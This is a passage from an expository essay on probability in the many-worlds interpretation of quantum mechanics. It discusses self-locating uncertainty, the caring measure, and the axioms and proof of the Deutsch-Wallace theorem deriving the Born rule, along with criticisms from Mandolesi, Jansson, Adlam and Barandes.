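The caring measure also affects Deutsch and Wallace's attempt to derive the Born rule from principles of rationality. Their proof assumes measurement neutrality, Wallace's name for the requirement that an agent be indifferent between two bets with the same initial quantum state, measured quantity and payoffs, however the experimenter carries out the measurement. It is hard to see why an agent that expects a single result should care how the device works, and Greaves allows that the assumption may have much stronger intuitive support on the subjective-uncertainty view. But an agent that cares about all its successors may have a reason to care about the device, because different devices can produce different branches.

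Take an atom whose "up" result has weight 1/3 and whose "down" result has weight 2/3, and pretend for the moment that we can count branches. A direct measurement produces one branch for each result. Alternatively, the experimenter can first couple the atom to a second system with three distinguishable states, so that the whole is in the state

(1/√3)(|up⟩|1⟩ + |down⟩|2⟩ + |down⟩|3⟩).

The experimenter then reads the second system and treats 1 as "up" and either 2 or 3 as "down". This also measures the atom's spin, and "up" and "down" have the same weights as before, but there are now three branches.

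An agent that cared equally about each successor would value a payment of $100 on "up" at 1/2 if the measurement were direct, and at 1/3 if it went through the second system. With the sure $50 worth 0.4, as before, the agent would take the spin payment in the first case and decline it in the second. This violates measurement neutrality, but that assumption contradicts the agent's belief that the number of its successors matters.

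Greaves does not recommend caring equally about each successor, since decoherence doesn't produce a definite number of them. She thinks measurement neutrality is true, because anyone who weights branches by the Born rule will satisfy it, but not obvious enough to serve as a premise for persuading someone who doesn't already accept the rule. She suggests accepting as more or less basic that a rational agent cares about its successors in proportion to their weights, with some support from the lack of plausible systematic alternatives. The proof's role is then to show that this position is internally coherent.

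### Uncertainty after the branching

Lev Vaidman looks for uncertainty after the measurement. *The Quantum Many-Worlds Interpretation, Simply Told* (2026) illustrates his idea with a cat watching an arrow that will point left or right. Before the measurement, it would be a mistake to ask for the probability that the cat will see "right", because one version of it will see each result. But if the cat keeps its eyes closed for a few seconds after the arrow has moved, there are then two cats, and each can be uncertain which way its own arrow points. In Vaidman's version, the observer takes a sleeping pill and wakes some time after the detector has registered a result. This is self-locating uncertainty, which concerns one's own place in the world and can remain when one knows everything else about the world. Greaves accepts that this uncertainty is genuine.

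Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue that almost every measurement includes a period after the world has branched but before the observer knows the result. Ordinary apparatus decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought. Observers may not have time to form a belief during this period, but they can work out afterwards what they should have believed. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, goes further and suggests that nearly all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are about our location among the branches.

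To find out how strongly an observer should believe in each location, Sebens and Carroll assume that the answer doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere in the universe. Suppose one detector shows a heart or a diamond, and a second shows a club or a spade, in the state

(1/√2)(|heart⟩|club⟩ + |diamond⟩|spade⟩).

Rewiring the second detector would pair the heart with the spade and the diamond with the club. This can't affect the probability of the heart, which concerns only the first detector, or that of the spade, which concerns only the second. But the spade occurs in the diamond's branch under the first wiring and in the heart's branch under the second. So the heart and the diamond must be equally probable. Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal amplitudes and obtain the Born rule.

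Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, questions whether there are two observers before anyone looks. We can write the state at that stage in two ways:

|ready⟩(|up⟩ + |down⟩) = |ready⟩|up⟩ + |ready⟩|down⟩,

where |ready⟩ is the observer, each of the other terms includes the apparatus and its surroundings, and we leave out the factor 1/√2. The symbol for the observer appears once on the left and twice on the right, but the two sides are equal. Kent finds it simpler to say that there is one observer, who has not yet interacted with the rest and isn't uncertain about any location.

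Sebens and Carroll agree that the theory does not uniquely define its branches. They choose to say that the whole world branches whenever any part of it does, because otherwise the number of observers would depend on how we divided the world into subsystems. They accept that, as a result, events in the Andromeda galaxy are almost certainly splitting observers on Earth all the time. Kent asks how such splitting could be compatible with relativity. He also asks what fact the observer is ignorant of, if the division into branches is partly our choice.

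Adlam and Barandes (2026) object in *Against Many Worlds* that nothing selects a branch for the observer. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble in a way that doesn't favour some colours. Similarly, the symmetry of a dartboard gives us no reason to expect darts to land evenly unless we assume something about how people throw them. Many-worlds has no such selection process, so they think that symmetries between branches can't justify any particular degrees of belief. This objection is stronger against assigning particular probabilities than against the uncertainty itself, since someone who wakes from Vaidman's sleeping pill doesn't know what the detector shows.

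An agent has to bet before the measurement, when Sebens and Carroll agree it has nothing to be uncertain about. In their example, Alice is offered a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 if a spin measurement with equally weighted outcomes gives "down". After the branching and before looking, each of her successors would calculate an expected gain of 0.5 × $30 − 0.5 × $20 = $5 and wish that she had accepted. It therefore seems reasonable for her to accept. But they describe her as deciding "how to distribute goods among her successors", which is different from deciding under uncertainty.

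The argument requires a principle that an agent's present choices should match their later preferences when the agent learns nothing relevant in between. Greaves finds a principle of this kind reasonable. Sebens and Carroll say that it still needs to be stated precisely and defended, and that some agents they consider rational violate existing versions of it.

Sebens and Carroll's quantum version of the Sleeping Beauty problem illustrates part of the difficulty. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters measure a spin whose two outcomes have equal weight. If the result is "up", they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day and wake her again on Tuesday. If it is "down", they wake her on Monday and leave her memory alone. Sebens and Carroll think that when she wakes remembering nothing after Sunday, she should consider the three possible awakenings equally likely, and so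 have a credence of 2/3 in "up". If Beauty used that number on Sunday to value a single payment in the "up" branch, she would give that branch more than its weight of 1/2.

They also admit that the argument works only if each successor cares solely about what happens in its own branch. And it doesn't directly cover an observer who sees the result at the instant of branching, although they think it would be odd if the right choice changed when an arbitrarily short delay shrank to zero. Greaves thinks the argument reaches the right conclusion but doesn't give the right reason for it. On her view, the person in her example signs the form because she cares more about the successor who gets chocolate, not because her successors briefly don't know where they are.

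### A stipulation about weights and choice

In a 1996 defence of the related many-minds interpretation, which Price quotes at length, David Papineau argued that the many-worlds view needs no better justification for letting probabilities guide choice than ordinary thinking about chance has. We normally choose the act with the best prospects according to the objective probabilities, a principle Papineau calls the decision-theoretical link. But we want the desired result to occur, and a highly probable result can still fail to occur. Papineau found no good answer to why we should then aim to make the result probable, and noted that many philosophers treat the link as a primitive fact. He concluded that believers in branching may simply stipulate that quantum weights guide rational choice, since there is no justification for the link on the usual view either.

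Price replies that the usual link between probability and action needs no stipulation. He imagines people who draw maps with blue lines where there is water and green baskets where there is food. It would be strange to ask why thirsty people should go to the blue lines, because the map is for finding water and food. He thinks probabilities are a similar guide for people who have to act without knowing what will happen. The many-worlds picture removes the ignorance that made the guide necessary. Until someone finds a replacement for that ignorance, a stipulation about weights has nothing to apply to.

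Price's reply depends on a pragmatist view of probability, which starts from how people use probability. Anyone who thinks of chance as a physical property of the atom still has to explain why that property should guide choice, so Papineau's comparison succeeds against them. Price accepts this and counts it as a reason to reject such theories of chance.

Adlam and Barandes object to the stipulation itself, because its supporters could give a sceptic no reason to follow it. They also argue that it would be a peculiar basic principle of reason, since it mentions squared amplitudes, which most possible worlds don't contain. And if scientists could add rules about what to believe to their theories whenever they liked, they couldn't test one theory against another. Wallace hopes a stipulation won't be necessary. He thinks that identifying objective probabilities with branch weights may let us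 derive the link between objective probability and personal belief from much weaker assumptions than a single-world theory requires.

### What happens to the old attitudes

In the running example, the agent used to be indifferent between a sure $50 and a 40% chance of $100. Whether it can still use this preference to value the spin payment depends on how it interprets branch weights.

If Saunders is right, the agent keeps its old attitude to uncertain outcomes. It doesn't know which outcome it will see, and it accepts the spin payment at a weight of 0.5 for the same reason it would have accepted an even chance. An agent whose attitudes to gambles never fitted expected utility keeps those attitudes too. Branching acts are still gambles from the agent's own viewpoint, so it has no reason to rank them differently.

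If the uncertainty is self-locating, the agent's old attitude toward uncertain outcomes applies directly only after the branching. An agent that hasn't yet seen the result is then in much the same position as one that has bet on the billionth digit of pi. It has either won or lost, and it doesn't know which. To use this attitude when choosing before the branching, the agent must also accept that it should act now as its successors will wish it had.

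Papineau's stipulation produces agreement on gambles by replacing chances with weights. It doesn't settle whether the agent is now uncertain about one future or concerned for many.

Under the caring measure, the agent can keep all its numbers, but they now describe its attitude to a population of future selves. The 40% figure used to measure how large a risk of ending up with nothing the agent would accept for a chance of $100. Now it has to measure how far the agent would let some successors go without so that others can have $100. Greaves believes the axioms of decision theory are as reasonable for this purpose as for the old one. Still, people who take large risks with their own money may refuse to make one person worse off for another's gain, and their past bets wouldn't reveal that refusal.

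## The Deutsch–Wallace theorem: its axioms and its proof

None of these readings of branch weights explains why an agent should weight its branches by the Born rule. In 1999, Deutsch proposed an answer. He claimed that a rational agent who believes quantum mechanics without its probability rule will still make every decision as if the Born rule were true. He defined rationality, also without reference to probability, using only constraints on preferences, such as transitivity.

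His central case is a game with two results of equal weight, which pays 1 unit of utility for "up" and 0 for "down". Let v be its value to the agent. Subtracting 1 from both payoffs gives a game that pays 0 for "up" and −1 for "down". Deutsch assumes that separate payoffs add up, so this game is worth v − 1. If the agent instead acts as banker in the original game and pays out the player's winnings, the agent gets −1 for "up" and 0 for "down". Since the bet only moves utility between player and banker, Deutsch takes the banker's position to be worth −v. The two new games have the same payoffs with the same weights and differ only in which result goes with which payoff. If the agent doesn't care about that difference, v − 1 equals −v, so v is 1/2.

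Deutsch handled unequal weights by coupling the atom to a second system, which divided the results into smaller ones of equal weight. When the weights were irrational, he bounded the game's value above and below by the values of games with rational weights.

Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, objected that the derivation fails because it includes hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, defended Deutsch but agreed that Deutsch had left important assumptions unstated. Deutsch had assumed many worlds without making this clear, and his critics had read him as discussing a theory with collapse. He had also relied on measurement neutrality and on a strong decision theory. If we read the payoffs as money, that theory makes it rational to stake one's home on a one-in-a-million chance of a prize as large as Europe's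 yearly output.

Wallace's later versions use weaker assumptions, but more of them. According to *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), measurement neutrality was an axiom for Deutsch in 1999 and for Wallace in 2003, but had become a trivial corollary by Wallace's 2012 book. It was already one in Wallace's *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), which derives the Born rule from ten axioms. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), Mandolesi rewrote the proof step by step, found some gaps and suggested corrections.

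### Acts, macrostates and rewards

Preparing an atom, measuring it and paying the agent are all physical processes, and without collapse the Schrödinger equation governs them all. Wallace can therefore represent the whole sequence by a single unitary transformation, a linear rule that turns the initial quantum state into the final one and preserves total weight. He calls such a transformation an act. In the running example, keeping the $50 is one act and taking the spin payment is another. The agent ranks the available acts, and the ranking may depend on its state when it chooses.

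In a deterministic universe, only one of these acts will happen. Wallace treats this as the old debate about free will, which the many-worlds interpretation does not make worse. Decision theory concerns the preferences an agent would have if it faced a choice, and we can describe those whether or not the choice arises.

Decoherence divides the space of quantum states into macrostates, each containing states that look alike on a large scale. The part of a quantum state that lies in one macrostate is a branch. How finely to divide the space is partly arbitrary, but a mathematical model has to use a definite division.

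The agent will be indifferent between many macrostates. In Wallace's example, someone offered a million dollars doesn't care about the colour of the cheque. A reward is a group of macrostates that are alike in everything the agent cares about. Here the three rewards are the large groups of macrostates in which the agent has $100, $50 and nothing. The weight that an act gives to a reward is the total weight of all the branches with that reward after the agent performs the act.

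Wallace assumes that the agent knows the quantum state of its own branch. This is unrealistic, but in practice the agent only needs to know the weights of the possible results. The agent can do nothing, or perform one act and then a further act in each resulting branch. It can't merge branches that have separated.

### What the agent can do

Four of the axioms, the richness axioms, guarantee that the agent has enough acts to compare. They put no constraint on its preferences.

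Reward availability means that the agent can always perform an act that gives all its successors a particular reward. In the formal version, the agent can also assign a different reward to each of several branches. Wallace justifies this by pointing out that one can always give people envelopes of cash.

Under branching availability, the agent can split its branch into new branches with any weights that add up to one. The axiom reflects experimenters' ability to prepare quantum systems in arbitrary states and then measure them. In the formal version, the split leaves the agent's reward unchanged. Wallace admits that both axioms describe a stylised decision problem.

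The erasure axiom is less obvious. It says that for any two states with the same reward, such as having $100 after the result "up" and having $100 after the result "down", there is an act available in each that leads to exactly the same final state, with the reward unchanged. For example, the agent might pocket the money and throw away the apparatus without recording the result. Nobody can control every particle in a discarded machine, which may make an exact match seem too much to ask, but Wallace uses this lack of control to support the axiom. The agent can't tell which of many possible erasures it is performing, so if any is available we should count them all as available, and some pair of them will end in the same state.

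Finally, problem continuity requires that if an act is available, so is every act sufficiently close to it. An agent that could perform one exact transformation but none close to it would need more precision than any physical agent has.

### What rationality requires

The other six axioms constrain the agent's preferences. Ordering requires the agent to have a complete and transitive ranking of the acts available to it. Wallace thinks this is more than intuitively reasonable, because an agent generally can't form and act on a coherent set of preferences that violates it. There are artificial exceptions. For example, someone who knows they will face three options drawn from a list of ten could arbitrarily choose a favourite from every possible set of three. But real decisions don't come with a definite list of options, and drawing one up would take too much effort.

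Diachronic consistency requires the agent's preferences to agree with those of its future selves. Suppose the agent performs an act, and each of its successors then has a choice between two further acts. If every successor finds the first at least as good as the second, the agent must find the plan that leads to the first at least as good as the plan that leads to the second. If at least one successor also strictly prefers the first, the agent must strictly prefer the first plan. The agent may disregard only successors in branches where it doesn't care what happens at all.

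Wallace argues that decisions take time to carry out, so an agent whose preferences kept changing along the way couldn't deliberate. People sometimes act against their future selves, for example by telling a friend not to let them order another glass of wine after the second. But we don't usually regard such conflicts as rational, and they occur against a background of general consistency, since the person still expects the friend to keep the promise. If branching were rare, an agent might treat its successors as other people. It could copy itself and send the copy to do a dangerous job, which would arguably be callous but not irrational. In the many-worlds picture, however, agents branch at least trillions of times a second, although any count is arbitrary. Wallace concludes that an agent in constant conflict with its successors could not act at all.

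Wallace considers the objection that there may be no such thing as rational action in a branching universe. He answers that the Born-rule strategy satisfies all the axioms, so at least one rational strategy exists. To show that the axioms are consistent, he constructs a small model with two rewards in which the agent always prefers the act that gives more weight to the better reward.

Mandolesi separates two ideas in diachronic consistency. The first is that preferences shouldn't change partway through a plan, which he derives from state supervenience, another of Wallace's axioms. The second is that only the branches in which two acts differ should affect the choice between them. He calls this a many-worlds version of Independence, the condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that lets us ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. An agent that cared about how outcomes were spread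 across its branches could violate the second idea without changing its preferences.

Microstate indifference means that the agent doesn't care which exact quantum state within a macrostate it is in. Wallace says that this is part of the definition of a macrostate, since if the agent did care, we would have drawn the macrostates too coarsely. He calls it "macrostate indifference" in the formal part of the paper. Mandolesi finds that the formal statement is stronger than the informal idea, and that the proof works without it.

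Branching indifference requires that the agent not care about branching that changes no one's reward. If a measurement turns an agent with $100 into a thousand successors with $100 each, the agent should neither seek it out nor avoid it. Critics have attacked this axiom in particular, and Wallace defended it at length in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*. If the agent expects to become just one of its successors, extra branching only adds uncertainty about something that doesn't matter to it. Even if that view is rejected, an agent cannot act on preferences about branching. It would have to keep track of every radioactive decay that might split it. It would also have to estimate how much branching its choice would cause over the whole future of the universe, because it would never reach a time when it could add up the results.

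Some of Wallace's critics replied that a rational ideal needn't be achievable. Wallace compares an agent that cares about branching to someone who wants to date a person with a prime number of atoms in their body. This someone could do nothing to bring the goal closer and would have to choose by other criteria, so those criteria better describe what they want. His main argument is that decoherence doesn't define a number of branches, so a preference about that number isn't about anything.

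State supervenience requires preferences between acts to depend only on the quantum states that the acts actually produce. If two transformations have the same effect on the agent's present state and differ only in their effects on other states, Wallace sees no reason for the agent to distinguish between them.

The axiom also allows a long series of measurements to count as one act, and Wallace's sceptic asks why the agent shouldn't care about the intermediate steps. One could answer that the games are brief and the agent spends its winnings only afterwards. Wallace prefers to extend his argument about branching. A process has no finest division into steps, just as a quantum state has no finest division into branches, so an agent can't base its preferences on the fine details of the sequence.

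The last axiom, solution continuity, requires that if the agent prefers one act to another, sufficiently small changes to the two acts don't affect the preference. Otherwise the agent would have to distinguish between acts with unlimited precision, which is physically impossible.

### Equal weights

The proof begins with two games. Game A pays $100 if the result is "up" and nothing if it is "down", and game B does the reverse. If the atom's amplitudes are a and b, the games lead to the states

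A: a|up⟩|$100⟩ + b|down⟩|$0⟩

B: a|up⟩|$0⟩ + b|down⟩|$100⟩.

By the erasure axiom, the successor with $100 can destroy the record of the result, and so can the successor with nothing. If we write |e⟩ and |e′⟩ for what remains after the erasure in the two cases, the games now lead to

A with erasure: a|e⟩|$100⟩ + b|e′⟩|$0⟩

B with erasure: b|e⟩|$100⟩ + a|e′⟩|$0⟩.

When a and b are equal, these are the same state, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between the two ways of producing it. Erasing the record leaves each successor's reward unchanged, so by branching indifference no successor minds the erasure. (Microstate indifference would not be enough, since throwing away the apparatus may itself cause branching.) By diachronic consistency, the original agent is indifferent between game A with and without erasure, and likewise for game B. Ordering makes indifference transitive,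 so the agent is indifferent between A and B.

The amplitudes may also differ in sign or phase without affecting the weights. Erasure can remove these differences too, so the argument requires only that the weights be equal.

In this argument, the agent doesn't care which result earned it the money, and nothing else distinguishes the two games. Wallace never assumes that the agent should treat "up" and "down" alike, or that branches of equal weight are equally likely.

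The argument fails if the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8. After the erasure, game A leaves $100 with weight 0.36 and game B leaves it with weight 0.64, and nothing a successor does can change the total weight of its branch. Wallace thinks this helps to explain why weights matter. If two games differ in something a successor cares about, the agent can include that in its utilities. The successors can erase anything they don't care about, and branching indifference covers any further splitting. Only differences in weight remain, and removing one would require a non-unitary transformation.

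### Unequal weights

The next pair of games shows that a branch of weight 2/3 counts the same as two branches of weight 1/3. Game C uses an atom with two possible results and pays $100 on the one with weight 2/3. Game D uses a system with three possible results, each of weight 1/3, and pays $100 on two of them. They lead to the states

C: √(2/3)|+⟩|$100⟩ + √(1/3)|−⟩|$0⟩

D: √(1/3)|+⟩|$100⟩ + √(1/3)|0⟩|$100⟩ + √(1/3)|−⟩|$0⟩.

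In game C, the successor with $100 can perform another measurement that splits its branch into two equal parts, X and Y, and leaves it with $100 in both. The whole state is then

C with branching: √(1/3)|X⟩|$100⟩ + √(1/3)|Y⟩|$100⟩ + √(1/3)|−⟩|$0⟩.

Wallace informally attributes this split to the erasure axiom, but in the formal proof it comes from branching availability. Branching indifference makes the successor indifferent to the extra measurement, and diachronic consistency makes the original agent indifferent to it too. With the extra measurement added, game C gives the same rewards as game D on branches of the same weights. Erasing the records then leaves both games in the same state, as with games A and B, so the agent is indifferent between C and D.

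The general proof splits the branches under both acts until they match. Suppose one act leaves $100 in branches of weights 0.3 and 0.2, and another leaves it in branches of weights 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 0.5 in both cases. We split each branch under the first act 4 to 1, the ratio of the second act's branches, and each branch under the second act 3 to 2, the ratio of the first act's branches. Both acts then leave $100 in four branches, with weights 0.24, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04. After doing the same for every other reward, we can erase the remaining differences. Since branching availability allows any weights, Wallace doesn't have to approximate them by fractions at this stage as Deutsch did.

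The result is the equivalence lemma: if each reward has the same weight under two acts, the agent must be indifferent between the acts. Measurement neutrality follows as a special case. "Up" has the same weight no matter how the experimenter measures a given atom's spin, so the agent must value a payment on "up" the same in every case.

### From weights to utilities

So far the agent might ignore some branches altogether, or even prefer less weight on the better reward. Two further lemmas rule this out.

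According to the nullity lemma, the agent is indifferent to what happens in a branch if and only if that branch has weight zero. If the weight is zero, changing what happens there doesn't change the quantum state, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent to the change. For the other direction, suppose the agent didn't care what happened in some branch of weight 0.3. Then it wouldn't care about a part of that branch with weight 0.25 either, and by the equivalence lemma it wouldn't care about any branch of weight 0.25. But branching availability lets the agent split its whole future into four branches of that weight. It would then be indifferent to everything in its future, which contradicts its preference for $100 over nothing.

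Mandolesi finds a gap in the last step, which assumes that an agent indifferent to each of several branches separately is indifferent to all of them together. In Savage's theory, we can prove this by changing the outcome in one event without changing it in the others. Quantum acts on different branches aren't independent in this way, because a unitary transformation must keep the branches orthogonal. Mandolesi suggests defining the branches an agent may disregard as those of weight zero, which removes the need for the lemma.

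By the dominance lemma, an agent choosing between acts that lead only to $100 or nothing must prefer the act that gives more weight to the $100. To compare weights of 0.5 and 0.4, for instance, we divide the future into branches of weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Both acts pay $100 in the first branch and nothing in the third, but only one pays $100 in the middle branch. The successor in the middle branch prefers the act that pays there, the other two successors are indifferent, and the middle branch counts by the nullity lemma. The agent therefore strictly prefers the act that gives $100 a weight of 0.5, by the second clause of diachronic consistency.

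Wallace can now construct a utility scale. He picks two rewards R and S, with R better than S, and gives them utilities 1 and 0. The utility of a reward T between them is the weight w at which the agent is indifferent between having T in every branch and having R in branches of total weight w and S in the rest. Ramsey measured utility this way, as did von Neumann and Morgenstern, but with chances instead of branch weights.

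Let R be $100, S be nothing and T be $50. By the dominance lemma, the agent's preference between the $50 and the branching act changes at a single weight of the $100, say 0.4. The agent must be indifferent at exactly 0.4, because if it still strictly preferred the $50 there, solution continuity would preserve that preference at weights very slightly above 0.4. The two continuity axioms also rule out rewards that are infinitely better than others, or better by an infinitely small amount.

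To value more complicated acts, we replace the intermediate rewards. Suppose an act gives $100 with weight 0.3, $50 with weight 0.5 and nothing with weight 0.2. The successors with $50 are indifferent between keeping it and exchanging it for a branching act that gives $100 with weight 0.4 and nothing with weight 0.6. By diachronic consistency, the original agent is also indifferent to this exchange. After the exchange, the $100 has a total weight of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and nothing has the other 0.5. Any other act whose rewards lie between nothing and $100 can be reduced in the same way to a single weight for the $100, and the dominance lemma then ranks the acts by that weight. A sure $50 reduces to 0.4, so the agent prefers the original act, which reduces to 0.5.

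The Born-weighted sum of utilities for the original act, 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0, is also 0.5. We can extend the scale beyond the first two rewards. If the agent is indifferent between a sure $100 and an act that gives $200 with weight 0.8 and nothing with weight 0.2, then $200 has a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Wallace uses continuity again to cover acts with infinitely many rewards.

### What the theorem establishes

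Suppose, then, that the available acts satisfy the richness axioms and the agent's preferences satisfy the rationality axioms. The theorem states that there is a utility function u on the rewards such that, for any available acts F and G, the agent prefers F to G if and only if EU(F) is greater than EU(G). Here

EU(F) = w₁u(r₁) + w₂u(r₂) + …,

where w₁ is the weight that F gives to the reward r₁, and so on. The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Mandolesi adds an axiom requiring the agent to have at least one strict preference, since for an agent indifferent to everything the theorem would hold trivially and reveal nothing about the weights.

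The theorem therefore determines how the agent combines its utilities, but not what they are. The utility of 0.4 for $50 came from the agent's own preferences among branching acts, and another agent could assign $50 a utility of 0.7 and still satisfy every axiom.

Savage's theory constrains the agent less, since two people who satisfy its axioms can assign different probabilities to the same event. Wallace points out that someone who is 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads violates no principle of decision theory. Philosophers usually connect personal confidence with objective chance by adding what David Lewis called the Principal Principle. In its simplest form, it requires an agent who knows the objective chance of an outcome to have exactly that degree of confidence in it. Most who use the principle take it as a postulate. Wallace claims that many worlds does better,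 because the corresponding link between weights and choices is a theorem.

He also compares a believer in many worlds who follows the Born rule with someone who believes in a single world, treats the Born rule as giving objective chances and accepts the Principal Principle. If the two have the same utilities, they would make exactly the same choices between bets, so we could not tell them apart by their behaviour. An agent that maximised expected utility before it came to believe in many worlds would therefore choose between gambles as it did before, provided it keeps its old utilities and follows the Born rule. Deutsch notes that we could tell such agents apart by asking them whether random processes occur, because the believer in many worlds will say no.

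### Why the proof needs many worlds

Wallace argues that the proof can't work for a theory that describes a single, observer-independent world, even though the axioms don't explicitly mention the number of worlds. By the equivalence lemma, an agent that knows two results have equal weight should be indifferent between betting on one and on the other, whatever else it knows. But if only one of them is going to happen, an agent that found out which would bet on that result and ignore the weights.

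Wallace illustrates this with Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions. Suppose a particle's quantum state is an equal superposition of being at a point x to the right of the origin and at its mirror image −x. Reflecting the quantum state about the origin leaves it unchanged, and Deutsch's argument for equal weights depends on this symmetry. But the particle is already on one side or the other, so a complete description of the situation is not symmetric, and an agent might reasonably prefer to bet on the side where the particle is. Assuming that the particle is equally likely to be on either side would be circular, because that is the probability we were trying to derive.

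A theory in which collapse is truly random has no hidden position to discover. But it needs a law for the probabilities of collapse, and as Barnum and colleagues pointed out in their discussion of Deutsch, one can easily write down a law that assigns different probabilities to results of equal weight. An agent that believed such a law would have good reason to prefer one result to another.

Wallace relates this to the old idea that the six faces of a die are equally probable because rotating the die turns any face into any other. In a single deterministic world, however, something about the throw must break the symmetry for the die to land on one face rather than another. We then have to assume a probability distribution over the ways of throwing it, so we haven't explained probability in terms of symmetry. When a quantum measurement leads to every result, nothing has to break the symmetry,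 and Wallace thinks symmetry can then explain probability.

The branches also need weights. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) applies the erasure argument to an imaginary universe that splits into branches without weights. The argument then makes every pair of branches equally probable, which leads to contradictions once a branch splits again. It gives consistent results if each branch has a weight that is divided among its later branches, as in quantum mechanics. The paper is unpublished, and Wallace warns that he may no longer endorse it.

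## Disputed premises of the theorem and the evidence for many worlds

An agent that can reasonably reject one of the axioms does not have to accept the theorem's conclusion. Most critics have attacked branching indifference, and that dispute is largely about whether branches can be counted. In a second paper on the proof, from 2018, Mandolesi examined each axiom and found most of Wallace's justifications weak and some of them in conflict with one another. Mandolesi accepted only the ordering axiom without complaint.

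### Whether it matters how a state came about

State supervenience makes preferences between acts depend only on the quantum states the acts produce. Mandolesi objects that a bet takes time and effort. Classical decision theory includes these in the payoffs, which works because we know roughly what people care about. We don't know everything a person who expected constant branching would care about, so we can't be sure our list of payoffs is complete.

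One might answer that an agent could judge the process by its result, because the final state contains traces of the process in memories and in the surroundings. But the proof applies the axiom just after an erasure, when those traces are supposed to be gone. Wallace himself answered that a process has no finest division into steps for an agent to care about. Mandolesi replies that we can still identify the important steps, such as a measurement or an erasure, even if there is no shortest one.

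In *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, Jansson raises an objection that applies even to an agent that cares only about its final rewards. The axiom covers agents in different starting states as well as different acts from the same state. If two agents with different pasts can choose between acts that lead to the same pair of final states, they must rank those acts the same way. But even if the laws are deterministic and an agent's preferences depend on its physical state, the two agents may rank the acts differently because they are in different physical states.

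Jansson illustrates this with a coin that lands at random. The chance of heads depends only on how someone sets up the flip, and Cyra, who is betting on it, doesn't know that chance. She would bet on heads after seeing 900 heads in 1,000 flips, and on tails after seeing 900 tails. She knows that the set-up, and therefore the chance, is the same in both cases, but neither preference is irrational, because her evidence differs.

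Someone who believes in many worlds and knows the branch weights, but not what role they should play in decisions, may be in a similar position. If past results can bear on how to weigh branches, two such agents who have seen different results could reasonably rank the same acts differently. We could rule this out by assuming a rule for weighing branches that doesn't depend on the agent's past. But Jansson points out that the theorem was supposed to establish such a rule without assuming anything about probability.

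Wallace's defenders could reply that an agent that knows the whole quantum state has nothing left to learn. Jansson answers that the state includes the weights but not their role in choice. The objection does not affect the argument for equal weights, an important step of the proof, because there the agent compares two acts from a single starting state, with a single record of past results, and both acts end in the same state.

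### Agreement with selves in other branches

Mandolesi tests diachronic consistency with three bets on spins whose two results have equal weight. Bet A pays $1,000 on "up" and costs the agent $100 on "down". Bet B pays $1,000 on "up" and nothing on "down". Bet C is bet B followed by bet A in the "down" branches only. If the agent would accept bet A on its own, and its successors in the "down" branches of bet B would accept it too, diachronic consistency requires the agent to prefer C to B.

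Preferring bet C to bet B is sensible under the Born rule, because C raises the weight of the $1,000 from 1/2 to 3/4 in return for a $100 loss with weight 1/4. An agent that hasn't yet accepted the Born rule may see the choice differently. Both bets leave some successors with $1,000, but the others get nothing under B and lose $100 under C. To prefer C, the agent has to think that the $1,000 branches matter more in C than in B. It must therefore already believe that some measure of how much sets of branches matter exists, even if it doesn't know which. Mandolesi finds nothing in quantum mechanics without the Born rule that requires this belief.

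Wallace's main defence was that agents in constant conflict with their successors could not act at all. But an agent that prefers B to C need not conflict with its successors. Its successor in a "down" branch can remember that another successor has just received $1,000 and reject bet A for that reason, although it would otherwise accept the bet. The earlier and later selves then agree about the plan. They violate only the requirement to ignore branches in which the options don't differ, and Wallace's argument about agency doesn't support that requirement.

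Wallace makes two further points about conflict over time. First, an agent can consider a plan made up of several acts only if it regards the later decisions as its own. Second, the person who makes a copy to do an unpleasant job has a motive to do so only because the copy's work can benefit the original. Separated branches can't affect one another, so an agent has no comparable reason to exploit a successor.

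These points show that an agent needs a good deal of consistency to get anything done, but they don't obviously show that every exception is irrational. People sometimes act against their future selves and remain agents, as Wallace allows, but the proof uses the axiom without exceptions. Mandolesi also objects to the name "rationality axioms", because it lets Wallace dismiss a rival strategy as irrational merely for violating them. Mandolesi prefers to call them "preference axioms" until someone shows that they are reasonable.

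In ordinary decision theory, one can defend an axiom by showing that people who follow it usually do better. Adlam and Barandes argue that this defence isn't available in the many-worlds picture, because "usually" refers to probability. Some people in that picture violate every sensible rule and prosper anyway. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems wise. We can't dismiss these agents as improbable while we are still trying to establish what probability is.

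Wallace's argument avoids this difficulty because he claims that without consistency there would be no agent at all, not that consistent agents will succeed. If he is right, agreement between earlier and later selves is more than a convenience, but the independence of branches still needs a separate defence.

### Erasure and the other richness axioms

An agent in Wallace's framework can't merge branches that have separated. The usual explanation is that records of what happened in each branch remain in the surroundings, and nobody can remove them all. But the erasure axiom requires two different histories to end in exactly the same quantum state, so no record of the difference can remain. Mandolesi concludes that Wallace relies on conflicting claims about records.

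Wallace appealed to the agent's inability to tell which of many possible erasures it is performing, but Mandolesi doubts that this is enough. If air and light have already carried away the records of "up" and "down", the states an agent can reach from "up" will be almost perpendicular to those it can reach from "down", and the agent's ignorance of exactly which state it will reach doesn't make the two sets overlap.

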